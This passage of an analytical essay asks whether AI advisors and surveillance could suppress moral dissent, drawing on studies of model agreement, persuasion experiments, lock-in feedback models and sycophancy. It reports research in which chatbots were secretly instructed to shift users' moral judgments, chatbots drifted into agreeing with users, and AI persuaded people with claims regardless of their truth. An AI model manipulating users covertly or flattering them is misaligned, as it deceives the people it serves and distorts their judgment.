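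Van Nuenen's newer study contains evidence for both sides. He had four models sort 11,565 posts from a relationship-advice forum into 70 categories, and all four chose the same category for only 17.8 per cent of them. In one post, a young woman with severe anxiety about large groups says her boyfriend insists that they spend every weekend with his family. One model classified this as a violation of her boundaries, another as an imbalance of effort, and the other two as different kinds of family trouble. People choosing from 70 overlapping categories might not have been unanimous often either.

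But when the same four models gave advice, they were all cautious in much the same way. On 153 posts where most human commenters told the writer to leave, often because of abuse or threats, the models recommended leaving about half as often as people did. They used words like "gaslighting" as readily as the commenters, but then suggested reflection and better communication. Van Nuenen does not treat the forum as the correct standard, and its users are known for being quick to recommend a break-up. The models he used were also small and cheap. Still, a comparison of verdicts could miss this shared tendency to identify a wrong but be cautious about recommending action.

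Language is another source of variety. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 freely downloadable models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, and found that their verdicts changed considerably with the language. On dilemmas that native speakers had judged in each language, the models' verdicts scored 0.75 out of 1 for matching the local majority in English, but 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The best model's reasoning relied mainly on weighing consequences in every language except Hindi. These results suggest that the models are mostly just worse at matching the moral views of Arabic and Hindi speakers, so the variation between languages does not preserve the real disagreements between their speakers.

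*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) supports this reading. It compared models' ratings in nine languages on two sets of cases, one where the right answer might depend on a country's institutions and one where it shouldn't. If the models had absorbed what speakers of each language have learned from living under their own courts and officials, the ratings should have diverged more across languages on the first set, but they didn't. Huang and colleagues also gave their questionnaire in Chinese, and each model's answers correlated at 0.95 or higher with its English answers.

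These findings conflict less than they appear to, because they are about different things.

| What researchers compared | Agreement between models | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| How often each of ten values wins | Correlation of 0.99 to 1.00 | Correlation of −0.79 to 0.98 |
| Verdicts on 500 short cases | 91% | 88% |
| Principles behind a verdict of "wrong" | Overlap of 0.69 | Overlap of 0.42 |
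| Verdicts on 100 scenarios | Alpha of 0.78 | Not measured |
| Choice among 70 labels for a relationship problem | All four agreed on 17.8% of posts | Not measured |

The models agree most about general priorities and clear cases, and least about how to interpret a messy situation. They may well give a user different opinions about her sister's wedding, but they are less likely to differ about what matters in life, which is usually what changes in a moral reversal.

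### What agreement between advisors is worth

Someone who asks ten advisors and hears the same answer ten times may feel that the matter is settled. How much the agreement is worth depends on whether the advisors would make the same mistakes. Suppose that the answer to a question is a number, and that each advisor gives the right number plus an error. The errors all have variance *s*², and the correlation between any two of them is *r*. Then the average of *n* answers has an error with variance

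*s*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

The average of *m* independent advisors would have an error with variance *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent advisors the group is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Ten advisors whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to 10/9.1, or about 1.1, independent advisors. At a correlation of 0.3, they are equivalent to about 2.7. Asking more advisors hardly helps, because the equivalent number, *m*, can never exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation. A thousand advisors with a correlation of 0.9 are still equivalent to only about 1.1.

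The correlation of 0.99 from Huang and colleagues measures how similar the models' priorities are, but *r* measures how similar their errors are, so it would be a mistake to put 0.99 into this formula. Advisors can agree because they are all correct, as when ten calculators all give 56 for seven times eight. Their agreement is weak evidence when they would have agreed even if they were wrong. Nobody can measure *r* on contested moral questions, because nobody has an answer key for them. It is probably high, since the companies train their models on much of the same text and reward them for answers that similar sorts of people approve of.

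Russo and colleagues came closest to testing this, if one treats the human share as the right answer. Their best single models missed it by 25 percentage points on average. Pooling ten equally good models would have cut this to about 8 points if their errors had been independent and leaned in no particular direction. Their actual panel missed by 22 points. Weaker models in the panel explain some of this, but the result is roughly what one would expect if the models mostly missed in the same direction.

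The formula also applies to people. Most of the millions of Europeans who accepted slavery in 1700 had learned to accept it from one another rather than examining it themselves, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments would have been. Still, a few people dissented, which might not happen among similar advisors. If 1,000 people each have a 1 per cent chance of rejecting a commitment and decide independently, at least one will almost certainly reject it. If 1,000 advisors have the same 1 per cent chance but always reach the same verdict, there is a 99 per cent chance that none will.

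### An advisor from 1750

If Londoners in 1750 had consulted an AI advisor trained on everything the British had written up to then, would it have told them that slavery should end?

Researchers have started to build models of the past, but none that could answer this question. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made 18 models covering the thirteenth to the twenty-first centuries. They wanted to help AI systems follow and anticipate moral change, because they feared that systems trained on today's opinions would help to lock those opinions in. But they started from Llama 3, a modern model whose training data already included material about abolition, and trained it further on old texts. They acknowledge that the resulting models had limited ability to reflect how values changed over time. In an early test of whether a system could predict the next century's values, projecting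 the recent trend in a straight line always did worse than both copying each century's values as they came and making a more elaborate projection.

A cleaner method is to train a model from scratch on old texts alone. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several such models, with training texts that end at different dates from 1875 to 1930. Parliament abolished slavery decades before even the earliest of these dates, so the training texts included plenty of abolitionist writing.

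Historical models do at least show what a system learns when its texts share a prejudice. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) trained a set of models on Polish texts from before 1918 and gave two of them the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia" to continue. The smaller one produced a newspaper column about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, a stock figure of the time. This was a single sample from a leading prompt. Given a neutral opening about news from Warsaw, the larger model wrote a birth notice. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a classical Chinese model, likewise reproduces its sources' views on women, ethnic groups and rank. Researchers could ask it about foot-binding, which a few Chinese writers had attacked by 1840 and China banned in 1912.

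The most elaborate study of this kind used Talkie, a model trained on English texts from before 1930. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had people guess how it would complete sentences such as one about a married woman who takes a job although her husband can support her. Afterwards, the participants lowered their rating of how much people a century ago cared about being good from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. A comparison group that did the same task with a modern model lowered theirs by only 0.15. People evidently found the old model's completions worse than they had expected. As Yakura and colleagues warn, this doesn't establish what people in 1930 believed.

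An advisor trained on British texts of 1750 would have read some attacks on slavery. Samuel Sewall, a Boston judge, had published one in 1700, Lay's book had appeared twelve years earlier, and an English translation of Montesquieu's *The Spirit of the Laws*, which mocks the usual excuses for slavery, came out in 1750. So a Londoner who asked the advisor for the case against slavery could probably have got it. But such writings were a tiny part of what the British had printed. The models that Huang and colleagues tested gave something close to the average view unless asked for another. Companies also adjust modern advisors to suit the people who rate their answers, and raters in 1750 London would probably have thought Lay's opinions rude and impractical.

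The people Brown describes knew slavery was cruel and lived with it. An advisor that had learned from them would perhaps have answered an ordinary question about slavery by agreeing that the trade was regrettable, urging masters to be kind, and pointing out how many livelihoods depended on sugar. An enthusiastic defence seems less likely. This answer is a guess, but it closely resembles the pattern van Nuenen found in modern relationship advice, where the models identified the harm but seldom told anyone to act on it.

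The comparison with 1750 may be too pessimistic about modern systems. Their training data includes abolition, women's suffrage and gay rights, which are all cases where the majority turned out to be wrong, and a user can ask them which of today's practices might look as bad in future. They are also much better at reasoning than the historical models, the largest of which are small by current standards. A strong enough reasoner might have noticed in 1750 that the British praised liberty while trading in slaves, even if no Quaker had pointed it out. But many clever people noticed and did nothing, and reasoning made little difference to the verdicts in Madur's study.

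A better reasoner would also have had the same gaps in its reading. *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, points out that written records are a biased sample of what people did. By 1750, slave-owners and merchants had published a great deal about slavery, while enslaved people had published almost nothing. Olaudah Equiano, a former slave, published his autobiography in 1789, two years after the London committee first met.

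## Does AI advice make people dissent less?

An advisor that made excuses for slavery in 1750 would have done little harm if Londoners had ignored it. People typically give other people's advice only 20 to 30 per cent of the weight in their own judgments, according to earlier research cited in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026). In the paper's own experiment, a language model's counterarguments still changed people's moral judgments substantially, although no comparison group heard counterarguments from a person.

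AI advice makes people dissent less only if it changes their minds and brings their views closer together. There is much stronger evidence that it changes minds than that it brings views closer together.

### Twenty dilemmas with a chatbot

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, made two versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. One argued from utilitarian principles, which hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. The other argued that people must keep to moral rules whatever the consequences. The researchers had 124 people judge 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, each person discussed all 20 with one of the two versions before judging them again. Two weeks later, they judged the dilemmas a third time, alone.

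Each dilemma described a harmful act and asked whether it was appropriate. In ten of them the harm did enough good that a utilitarian would accept it (useful harms), and in the other ten it did not (pointless harms). A person's utilitarian score is the share of pointless harms she rejects minus the share of useful harms she rejects. Someone who rejects nine of the ten pointless harms and five of the ten useful ones scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Her rule-based score is the share of useful harms she rejects divided by one minus her utilitarian score, which gives 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. With separate scores, one can rise while the other stays the same.

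Each version of the chatbot did raise the score that matched its principles, and left the other score roughly where it was. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their rule-based scores and 0.98 in their utilitarian scores. Two weeks later, these differences had fallen to 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues call this decay slight, which seems an understatement for the rule-based scores, but a good part of the effect lasted. They think this shows that people had absorbed the arguments. It could also show that people remembered what they had decided, since the third test used the dilemmas they had already discussed.

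Lyu and colleagues recruited 300 Americans for a second experiment and analysed the answers of 274. Some discussed the dilemmas with one of the chatbots and others judged them alone. Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies, including legal euthanasia, compulsory organ donation, gun restrictions and government surveillance. The utilitarian chatbot had no detectable effect on these ratings through people's moral inclinations. The rule-based one seemed to make people less willing to vote for each of the 11. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who worry about doing wrong would rather leave things as they are. If so, a rule-based advisor would hinder any movement that wants to reverse a moral commitment.

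This second result is weaker than it sounds because it combines two estimates: the chatbot strengthened people's attachment to rules, and people more attached to rules liked the policies less. That doesn't establish that people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot liked the policies less, as a group, than people who had talked to nobody. Most of the policies also involved killing or compulsion, so people may have disliked those things more than they disliked change.

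A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion as the first. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to make their judgments stricter or more lenient. The chatbot shifted judgments in both directions, and the effect was larger two weeks later. Persuasion usually fades, so the experiment needs repeating with more people.

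The researchers in all these experiments set out to influence people, but none measured whether people ended up agreeing with one another more. Lyu and colleagues made their participants disagree more by giving them chatbots with opposite principles. If everyone shifts by the same amount in the same direction, they remain as far apart as before. The worry about dissent therefore depends on the advisors having similar priorities, as the ten models that Huang and colleagues compared seem to, and on the people who start furthest from the advice moving the most.

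### The chatbot that gave way

*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) reports a very different result from the same model. The researchers recruited 266 Americans and assigned each person one of 50 everyday controversies, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. About two-thirds of the participants debated the question for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue against their position. The others read a statement of the opposing position and could search the web.

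On a five-point scale, the readers' opinions moved 0.75 points on average. The debaters' opinions moved 0.87 points in ordinary debates and 0.93 in personalised ones, where the chatbot had information about them. Neither figure was clearly different from the readers'. The chatbot's position moved 1.19 points in ordinary debates and 1.48 in personalised ones. In 133 of the 166 debates, the two sides ended up closer without swapping places. The chatbot had moved further in 89 of these and the person in 36. In a debate about compulsory community service, for example, the chatbot softened its opposition after one participant described coming to love volunteering because of a school requirement.

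These figures show only that debating a chatbot changed opinions about as much as reading one of its statements did, because the comparison group had read an argument too. They don't show that people are immune to AI arguments. The researchers also counted movement in either direction, so someone whose original view grew stronger counted as having moved.

Lyu's participants may have changed more for several reasons. They had 20 discussions instead of one, and most people have firmer opinions about children and schools than about contrived emergencies. Lyu's chatbots also had principles to stick to, while Jiang's tended to concede. Moscovici's confederates, who called blue slides green, had hardly any influence when they were inconsistent, and a chatbot that concedes after a few messages may have little influence for the same reason.

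### Persuasion that fades

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, against human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. In the main experiments, the persuaders used text conversations to try to get British participants to support particular policies. AI moved people about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 8 for champion debaters, who had researched the issues and could win up to £1,000.

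The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The persuaders who made the most factual claims were the most persuasive, and it hardly mattered whether the claims were true.

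Among people who opposed a policy at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI for a quarter of an hour, against 24 to 34 per cent after talking to different groups of human persuaders. A shift that large would quickly shrink a dissenting minority if it lasted, but most of the effect wore off. When the researchers questioned people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. A dissenter persuaded by one conversation with a chatbot will probably return to their original view, but one who talks to it every day may not. Hackenburg and colleagues think the real consequences may depend on how often people converse with AI.

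The AI argued for whatever it was told to, so it could also argue for unpopular causes. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap persuasion might help grassroots activists compete with richer opponents. A small group with a good chatbot could reach far more people than Thomas Clarkson could by making his case town by town. But they also note that the companies that build these systems can decide which positions the systems will argue for. A campaigner who relies on AI therefore needs one of a handful of companies to allow their position, whereas Benjamin Lay needed only one printer willing to take his book.

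### How a shared advisor could lock in a mistake

Experiments that last a few weeks can't show what happens when an advisor also learns from the people it advises. Companies train new models partly on what users write and prefer, so users' opinions may return to them as advice. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), whose lead author also led the ProgressGym project, presents a mathematical model of this loop. In the model, a group of people and one AI advisor try to estimate an unknown number. Each round goes as follows.

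1. Every person measures the number, with a random error.
2. The advisor collects everyone's current estimate, along with how confident each person is. It multiplies each person's confidence by a weight *a*, and combines the estimates.
3. Each person receives the advisor's combined estimate, multiplies its confidence by a weight *b*, and combines it with her own measurements.

The mistake is in the third step, where each person treats the advisor's estimate as new evidence, although it is partly based on what she told it earlier. She counts her own measurements twice and becomes too confident. The advisor then learns from her overconfidence and passes it on to everyone else.

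If *N* is the number of people plus the advisor, each trip round this loop multiplies the borrowed confidence by

(*N* − 1) × *a* × *b*

When this is more than 1, the borrowed confidence grows exponentially, while each person's own evidence grows by only one measurement per round. Eventually, new measurements barely change the group's estimate.

Suppose there are 100 people and one advisor (*N* = 101), with weights of 0.1 and 0.2. Since 100 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2, borrowed confidence doubles each time it goes round the loop, which takes two rounds. For simplicity, we assume the advisor makes no measurements itself. We can then express confidence as the number of measurements that would justify it.

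| Round | Measurements each person has made | Measurements that would justify her confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 | 114 |
| 20 | 20 | 4,072 |

By round 20, each person is more confident than she would be if she had seen all 2,000 of the group's measurements, and she gives the advisor 99.5 per cent of the weight in her opinion. If both weights are 0.05, the product is only 0.25. Her confidence then settles at about a third more than her own measurements justify, and everyone eventually gets the right answer.

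### Is anything in the model like a moral truth?

Qiu and colleagues prove that above the threshold the group never settles on exactly the right number, but it could still be very close. In the example with weights of 0.1 and 0.2, the answer people get stuck on is about as accurate as the average of more than 500 separate measurements, which is far better than anyone could do alone in 20 rounds.

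The group does well in the model because people's errors are independent and mostly cancel out. People who disagree with the majority have just had unlucky measurements, and the group loses little when they give in. Errors that nearly everybody shares, like the acceptance of slavery in 1700, don't cancel out, so the group would be wrong with or without an advisor.

Suppose we change the model so that 99 people measure with the same bias and one measures correctly. Without the advisor, everyone would keep their own view. With the advisor, and a product above 1, the person who measures correctly ends up believing what the others believe, because her own measurements count for almost nothing. The group would then have no one who could correct the error, even though the feedback loop did not cause it.

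The levels of trust are also open to question. Weights of 0.1 and 0.2 look modest, and with millions of users even tiny weights would easily pass the threshold, because the advisor adds up the confidence of all its users. If it treated them together as a single voice, *a* would be 1/(*N* − 1), the number of users would no longer affect the threshold, and lock-in would require *b* to be greater than 1, meaning people would have to trust the advisor more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group gets larger.

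*b* also discounts the advisor's confidence without limiting its influence, so a weight of 0.2 can still end with the advisor supplying 99.5 per cent of a person's opinion. If people never let advice count for more than 30 per cent, however confident the advisor was, their own evidence would eventually outweigh the advice and there would be no lock-in. The research on advice suggests that most people have some such limit, but they may not keep to it with an advisor they have used for years.

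### Simulated users and real ones

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation with words instead of numbers. They had a small language model play 100 people with opinions on four political questions from Reddit, such as whether population decline is good for young people. The same model played an authority that summarised the group's opinions and announced the result. On all four questions, the simulated people converged on a view near one end of the range, although they had begun fairly evenly divided on at least one.

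The simulated people had little chance to do anything else. The researchers told them to consult the authority every round and how much to trust it, and gave them no new evidence. They were all copies of one model. The simulation shows that an advisor with no knowledge of its own can produce a consensus from the opinions it collects, but not how often real people would go along with it.

To study real people, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website over about a year. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned and picked out those to do with morality, politics or religion. To measure how varied these were, they arranged all the concepts in a tree, with broad subjects dividing into narrower ones, and checked how far apart on the tree two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. The measure ranges from 0,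 if the concepts are all the same, to 1, if they are all unrelated.

Among people using GPT-4, the variety of these moral and political concepts fell over the year, but among people using the cheaper GPT-3.5 it rose. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but admit that this wouldn't explain such a difference in moral subjects. The better evidence for a loop is that the trend turned downwards each of the three times the site switched to a newer version of a model, trained on newer human data. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures of variety fell after such switches, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

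Even a clear fall in this measure would not clearly show that people dissent less, because it tracks the subjects people mention more than their opinions. Two people who take opposite sides on abortion may well mention the same concepts, so a society could lose many of its topics of conversation and keep its dissenters. It could also lose its dissenters and keep its topics, since people who agree about everything may still be interested in different things.

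### Agreeing too early

In the lock-in model, people keep measuring even after the results stop affecting them. In "The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities" (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman studied a situation in which the evidence itself stops coming in. He simulated researchers choosing between two options, one slightly better than the other. They learned about an option only by trying it, and each tried whichever looked better so far. Communities in which everyone saw everyone else's results agreed faster than those in which people saw only their neighbours' results, but they were more likely to agree on the worse option.

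A simplified example shows why. Suppose that an old treatment cures half of all patients and a new one cures 60 per cent, though nobody knows this yet. Five clinics try the new treatment on ten patients each, and doctors abandon it if it cures fewer than half. If the clinics pool their results, there is a 6 per cent chance that all of them will abandon the better treatment, and nobody will ever find out that they were wrong. If each clinic relies on its own ten patients, it has a 17 per cent chance of abandoning the treatment, but the chance that all five will do so is about 1 in 8,000. At least one clinic almost always continues, and the others can learn from it later.

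In a 2010 paper, Zollman uses research on stomach ulcers as his historical example. Most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers after a large study in the 1950s failed to find bacteria in people's stomachs. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that bacteria do cause ulcers.

The same thing could happen with ways of living. The Quakers who freed their slaves gave their neighbours some evidence that a respectable household could manage without slaves, which discussion alone would not have provided. If everyone consults an advisor that pools everyone's experience and recommends the arrangement that looks best so far, fewer people may try the alternatives. Zollman also found that stubborn people can keep a community from abandoning an option. But when people were stubborn and also heard little from one another, the communities in his model never agreed.

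Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later showed, in "In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?" (2017), that communication does harm only when the problem is hard, with few researchers, little data and options that are nearly as good as each other. Otherwise, more communication is better. If the five clinics had treated a hundred patients each, pooling their results would have been practically safe. Moral experiments look like the hard case, since few people try them and the results take years to appear. But a popular AI advisor has hundreds of millions of users, and Zollman's effect shrinks as the number of people grows. Zollman's result is a reason to worry about early agreement, but it isn't strong evidence that AI will produce it.

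### Assistants that hold on to old values

People may not all consult the same advisor in future, because companies are starting to offer assistants that remember and adapt to each user. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind examined what would happen if everyone had one. In their model, each assistant estimates its user's values from the past and acts on that estimate, which pulls the user back towards their earlier views. Meanwhile, the world changes and each person gradually adjusts to it.

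If the world changes at a steady speed, people's values lag behind it by a fixed number of steps:

1/*w* + *g*/(*kw*)

Here *w* is how quickly people learn from their surroundings, *g* is how strongly the assistant pulls them back, and *k* is how quickly it updates its picture of them. With the standard settings (*w* = 0.05, *g* = 0.1 and *k* = 0.1), people without assistants are 20 steps behind and people with them are 40. If the pull is five times as strong, people with assistants are 120 steps behind. If the assistant instead updates five times as fast, they are only 24 steps behind, so most of the extra lag in the model comes from assistants having an outdated picture of their users.

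The effect is larger when institutions also follow public opinion. If institutions and people respond to each other equally quickly, society without assistants changes at half the speed that outside pressures alone would produce. With assistants on the standard settings, it changes at a third of that speed. Users may not notice, because in this model they trust an assistant as long as it agrees with them. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap", in which a person and their assistant fall behind together while the person continues to trust the assistant.

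In this model, the *environment*, meaning the set of values that works best in current conditions, takes the place of truth. Tomašev and colleagues assume that people ought to move towards it, which they admit is a serious limitation, since conditions can also change in a way that erodes human rights. An assistant that held people back from the new values would then protect those rights. If assistants slowed good and bad reversals equally, a society would be right for the same share of the time as before, though each error would last longer.

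The model is also hard to apply to dissent. In it, people are badly adapted when their values don't fit their surroundings, and by that standard hardly anyone in Pennsylvania was worse adapted than Lay. Tomašev and colleagues do say, however, that resistance can be a moral necessity. The people in the model also need no critics, because they learn what to value from the world itself. And an assistant that had learned Lay's values and kept pulling him back to them would have made it harder for his neighbours to wear him down.

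### An ally who agrees with everyone

Assistants may support dissenters even if nobody designs them to, through *sycophancy*, the tendency of an AI system to agree with its user. Jiang's chatbots were supposed to oppose people but drifted towards agreeing with them, and at least half of the people who debated them rated their sycophancy 5 or more out of 9. In Asch's experiments, one partner was enough for most people to resist an otherwise unanimous majority. An assistant could be that partner for anybody with a phone, including someone in a small town who has never met anyone with the same doubts. It could also find sources, draft letters and explain the law, all of which *ONE* magazine had to get from a few volunteers.

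But Asch's partner was useful because he seemed to be another person looking at the same lines. A chatbot that agrees with everybody gives its user no information about who is right. Jiang and colleagues found that people noticed the chatbot's drift but greatly underestimated it, so a user might mistake its agreement for an independent opinion. If dissenters and slaveholders all have agreeable assistants, both groups will find it easier to stay as they are. The dissenters' arguments may also get worse. Frank Kameny could not have prepared to face the psychiatrists by talking to someone who agreed with everything he said.

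An assistant might also keep dissenters apart. The Daughters of Bilitis and the National Woman's Party both gave their members company as well as a cause. Someone who can get sympathy from an assistant at any time has less reason to risk looking for other dissenters. These private conversations also wouldn't count toward anyone else's threshold in Granovetter's model, because nobody else sees them. A country could have many such dissenters, each comfortable and convinced that there were no others. This is a guess, and an assistant could equally well tell its user which group to join.

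Whether an assistant encourages or discourages dissent may depend on what the user says first. Someone who says that eating meat is wrong and asks for help with a leaflet will probably get the help, while someone who asks whether eating meat is wrong will probably get the usual answer. AI would then help people who already dissent more than it helps people who might have started to. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) similarly argue in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* that even small groups develop different outlooks from their members' experience, but that a system everybody shares may prevent these differences from emerging. Much of the evidence they review is about writing style, which is very different from moral conviction.

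Thomas Clarkson became an abolitionist because of the reading he did for a student essay. An AI advisor could have given him Benezet's best arguments in a minute, and he might have handed in the essay and forgotten them.

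## Would AI surveillance stop dissent before it can organise?

When Thomas Clarkson went to Bristol and Liverpool in 1787 to question sailors about the slave trade, the traders soon knew who he was, and in Liverpool a gang tried to push him off a pier. The traders would have had more trouble finding out which sailors had talked to him. New movements often rely on their opponents not knowing who is involved. Readers of the gay magazine *ONE* were safer than its editors because nobody could trace them all. A government that uses AI to learn who reads what, who meets whom and who breaks minor laws might stop a movement while it still consists of a few nervous people.

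### Why a society might need lawbreakers

Moxie Marlinspike, a programmer who later helped create the encrypted messaging app Signal, argued in 2013 that Americans would probably not have legalised marijuana or same-sex marriage if the police had caught everyone who broke the earlier laws. The security specialist Bruce Schneier made this part of a general theory of social progress in *Surveillance Kills Freedom By Killing Experimentation* (2018). Their argument goes roughly like this.

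1. People learn that a forbidden practice is harmless by trying it, or by knowing somebody who has.
2. They can do this only if the police miss most offenders.
3. A society lifts the ban only after enough people have learned that the practice is harmless.
4. So if the police caught every offender, the ban would stay, however mistaken it was.

Marlinspike thought people's surroundings shape what they are able to want, so free speech could not replace the experiment. Someone who has never met a same-sex couple can hear every argument for letting them marry and still find the idea bizarre. In Minnesota, sex between men was illegal until a court struck down the law in 2001. The state allowed same-sex marriage twelve years later, and some of the couples who married that year had got together before the ruling.

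Schneier thinks privacy matters most at the start of a moral change, when people are experimenting and finding one another. Later, their openness wins over the majority. He also expects surveillance to produce new bans. Many people tolerate gambling or unfamiliar sexual habits because they don't have to see them, and some would demand a law against them if they did.

### How well the argument fits

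The concern that surveillance would stop dissent before it can organise best fits the history of same-sex relationships. Evelyn Hooker could find gay volunteers for her study only because the police had not caught them. If the laws against gay sex had been perfectly enforced, the only gay men available to her would have been celibate or in prison.

But strict enforcement can also turn people against a law. President Ulysses Grant said in 1869 that he knew no better way to get a bad law repealed than to enforce it strictly. In 1954 an English court jailed Lord Montagu and two other men for homosexual offences, and the public unease that followed helped bring about the committee that recommended reform in 1957. In Texas, the police arrested two men in 1998 for having sex in a private flat, and in 2003 the Supreme Court used their case to strike down all remaining sodomy laws. Those laws had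 lasted partly because the police enforced them so rarely that few people had the chance to challenge them.

Grant's rule works only if the law catches people whom the public cares about. In 1969, 4 per cent of Americans told Gallup that they had tried marijuana, and 12 per cent wanted it legal. By 2023, about half had tried it and about 70 per cent wanted it legal. Punishing half the country would probably have ended the ban within a year or two, but punishing the 4 per cent in 1969 might have ended marijuana use instead. Perfect enforcement would therefore be most dangerous to a practice that is still rare.

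Both marijuana figures rose, as Marlinspike and Schneier would predict, although some people probably tried the drug because they already approved of it. A society can also learn from experiments elsewhere, as long as people somewhere are free to try them. Americans could look to the Netherlands, which had tolerated the sale of small amounts since the 1970s, and once a few American states legalised the drug, the others could watch what happened.

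Schneier's claim about Prohibition is harder to accept. He suggests that with modern surveillance the ban might have lasted to this day, because the police would have found the speakeasies and people would have talked less about the harm the ban did. But most adults in 1920 remembered legal drinking, and campaigning for repeal was legal. Better surveillance would have helped the ban by depriving its opponents of their best complaint, that it didn't work. Pierre du Pont, for example, might have gone on supporting a ban that worked. The government would still have wanted the tax revenue in 1933, however, so surveillance would probably have delayed repeal rather than prevented it.

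Schneier also mentions the end of slavery, but owning no slaves was legal, so the Quakers could try out their alternative without breaking any law. Vegetarians can likewise legally abstain from meat. The experimentation argument applies to reversals that lift a ban. When a reversal would impose a ban, dissenters can usually set an example by abstaining, but they still need to publish and meet, which surveillance threatens in a different way.

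Lawbreaking helped the abolitionists, though their argument didn't depend on it. In 1838 Frederick Douglass escaped from slavery in Maryland by train, using the papers of a free Black sailor who did not look much like him. The conductor barely glanced at the papers. Software that compared faces would have stopped Douglass before he left the state, and the movement would have lost its most famous speaker.

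### What else the gaps protect

Imperfect enforcement also lets some murderers escape, and a society cannot easily limit it to harmless experiments. KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026) reports that San Diego's police credited their roughly 500 number-plate cameras with helping to solve 941 cases, make 706 arrests and recover 689 stolen vehicles since 2023. The police might have solved some of those cases anyway, but the cameras very likely made some difference. Bad causes have also benefited from gaps in enforcement. The gangs that kept Black voters from the polls in the 1870s often wore masks, and for a long time the privacy of the home protected men who beat their wives.

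One reply is that most serious crimes have a victim who can go to the police. Two men who have sex in private, or friends who share a joint, have no reason to report each other, so the police can catch them only through surveillance or an informer. Surveillance may therefore make more difference to consensual offences than to burglary. But children often can't report what adults do to them, and fraud victims may not know that they have lost anything. The reply is a reason to be more careful about watching private life than about investigating complaints, but not a reason to want ineffective police.

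David Brin, a science fiction writer, objects to the idea of hiding from surveillance. Cameras get smaller and cheaper every year, and Brin (2015), in *What elites DO to us is more important than what they know*, challenges anyone to name a society that has reliably kept its powerful people from seeing. He would rather have citizens watch the state. His example is a woman in Philadelphia whose boyfriend had been accused of assaulting the police officers who beat him. She asked local businesses for their security footage, and the footage led prosecutors to drop the charges and indict two of the officers. Brin thinks citizens do not need to see as much as the state does if they can see enough to punish officials who abuse their power.

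Brin's remedy of having citizens watch officials can protect dissenters from officials who break the rules, for example by beating them, but it can't help much when the majority likes the rules. When the federal government dismissed Frank Kameny in 1957 for being gay, it acted openly and within its own rules. Footage of the officials would not have embarrassed them, because most Americans agreed with them. For many gay people, exposure was itself the punishment, and watching the people who exposed them would not have undone it. Brin accepts that citizens can hold officials to account in this way only in a society that is already largely free.

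### Assistants that obey the law

Like the police, printers, landlords and doctors help enforce a ban when they refuse to assist lawbreakers. If enough of them quietly agree to assist, the ban is weak. The New York clergy who helped women get illegal abortions relied on doctors who were willing to help. If people start arranging their travel, payments and letters through AI assistants that refuse to help with anything illegal, much of this quiet cooperation could disappear even without surveillance.

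OpenAI's first Model Spec (2024), which set out how the company wanted its models to behave, told them not to promote, facilitate or engage in illegal activity. Under a strict reading of that rule, an assistant could help people argue against a law but could not help with the kind of illegal experiment that Schneier thinks they need. In 1955 it could have edited an article for *ONE* about the unfairness of sodomy laws but could not have helped two men find a hotel. In 1838 it could have drafted a petition against slavery but could not have told Douglass which train to take.

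In some countries, AI surveillance would restrict argument as well as organising, because the law there restricts argument. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* gives the example of Chinese models, which do not answer questions about the Tiananmen Square protests.

There are good reasons not to let an assistant decide which laws deserve obedience. A company that allowed this would give its staff's moral views great influence, and people who wanted to evade taxes or buy weapons would have arguments ready for why the assistant should help them. Users can also ask a friend or run a freely downloadable model on their own computer, and gay men were able to find hotels before assistants existed.

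An assistant could instead refuse only what is seriously harmful, whether or not it is legal. That would probably be an improvement, but somebody has to judge what is harmful. In 1955 most psychiatrists thought that the two men were ill, and an assistant trained on psychiatric textbooks might have sent them to a clinic. Still, an assistant that refuses is much less dangerous than one that informs the police, because its user can ask elsewhere.

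### The cost of watching

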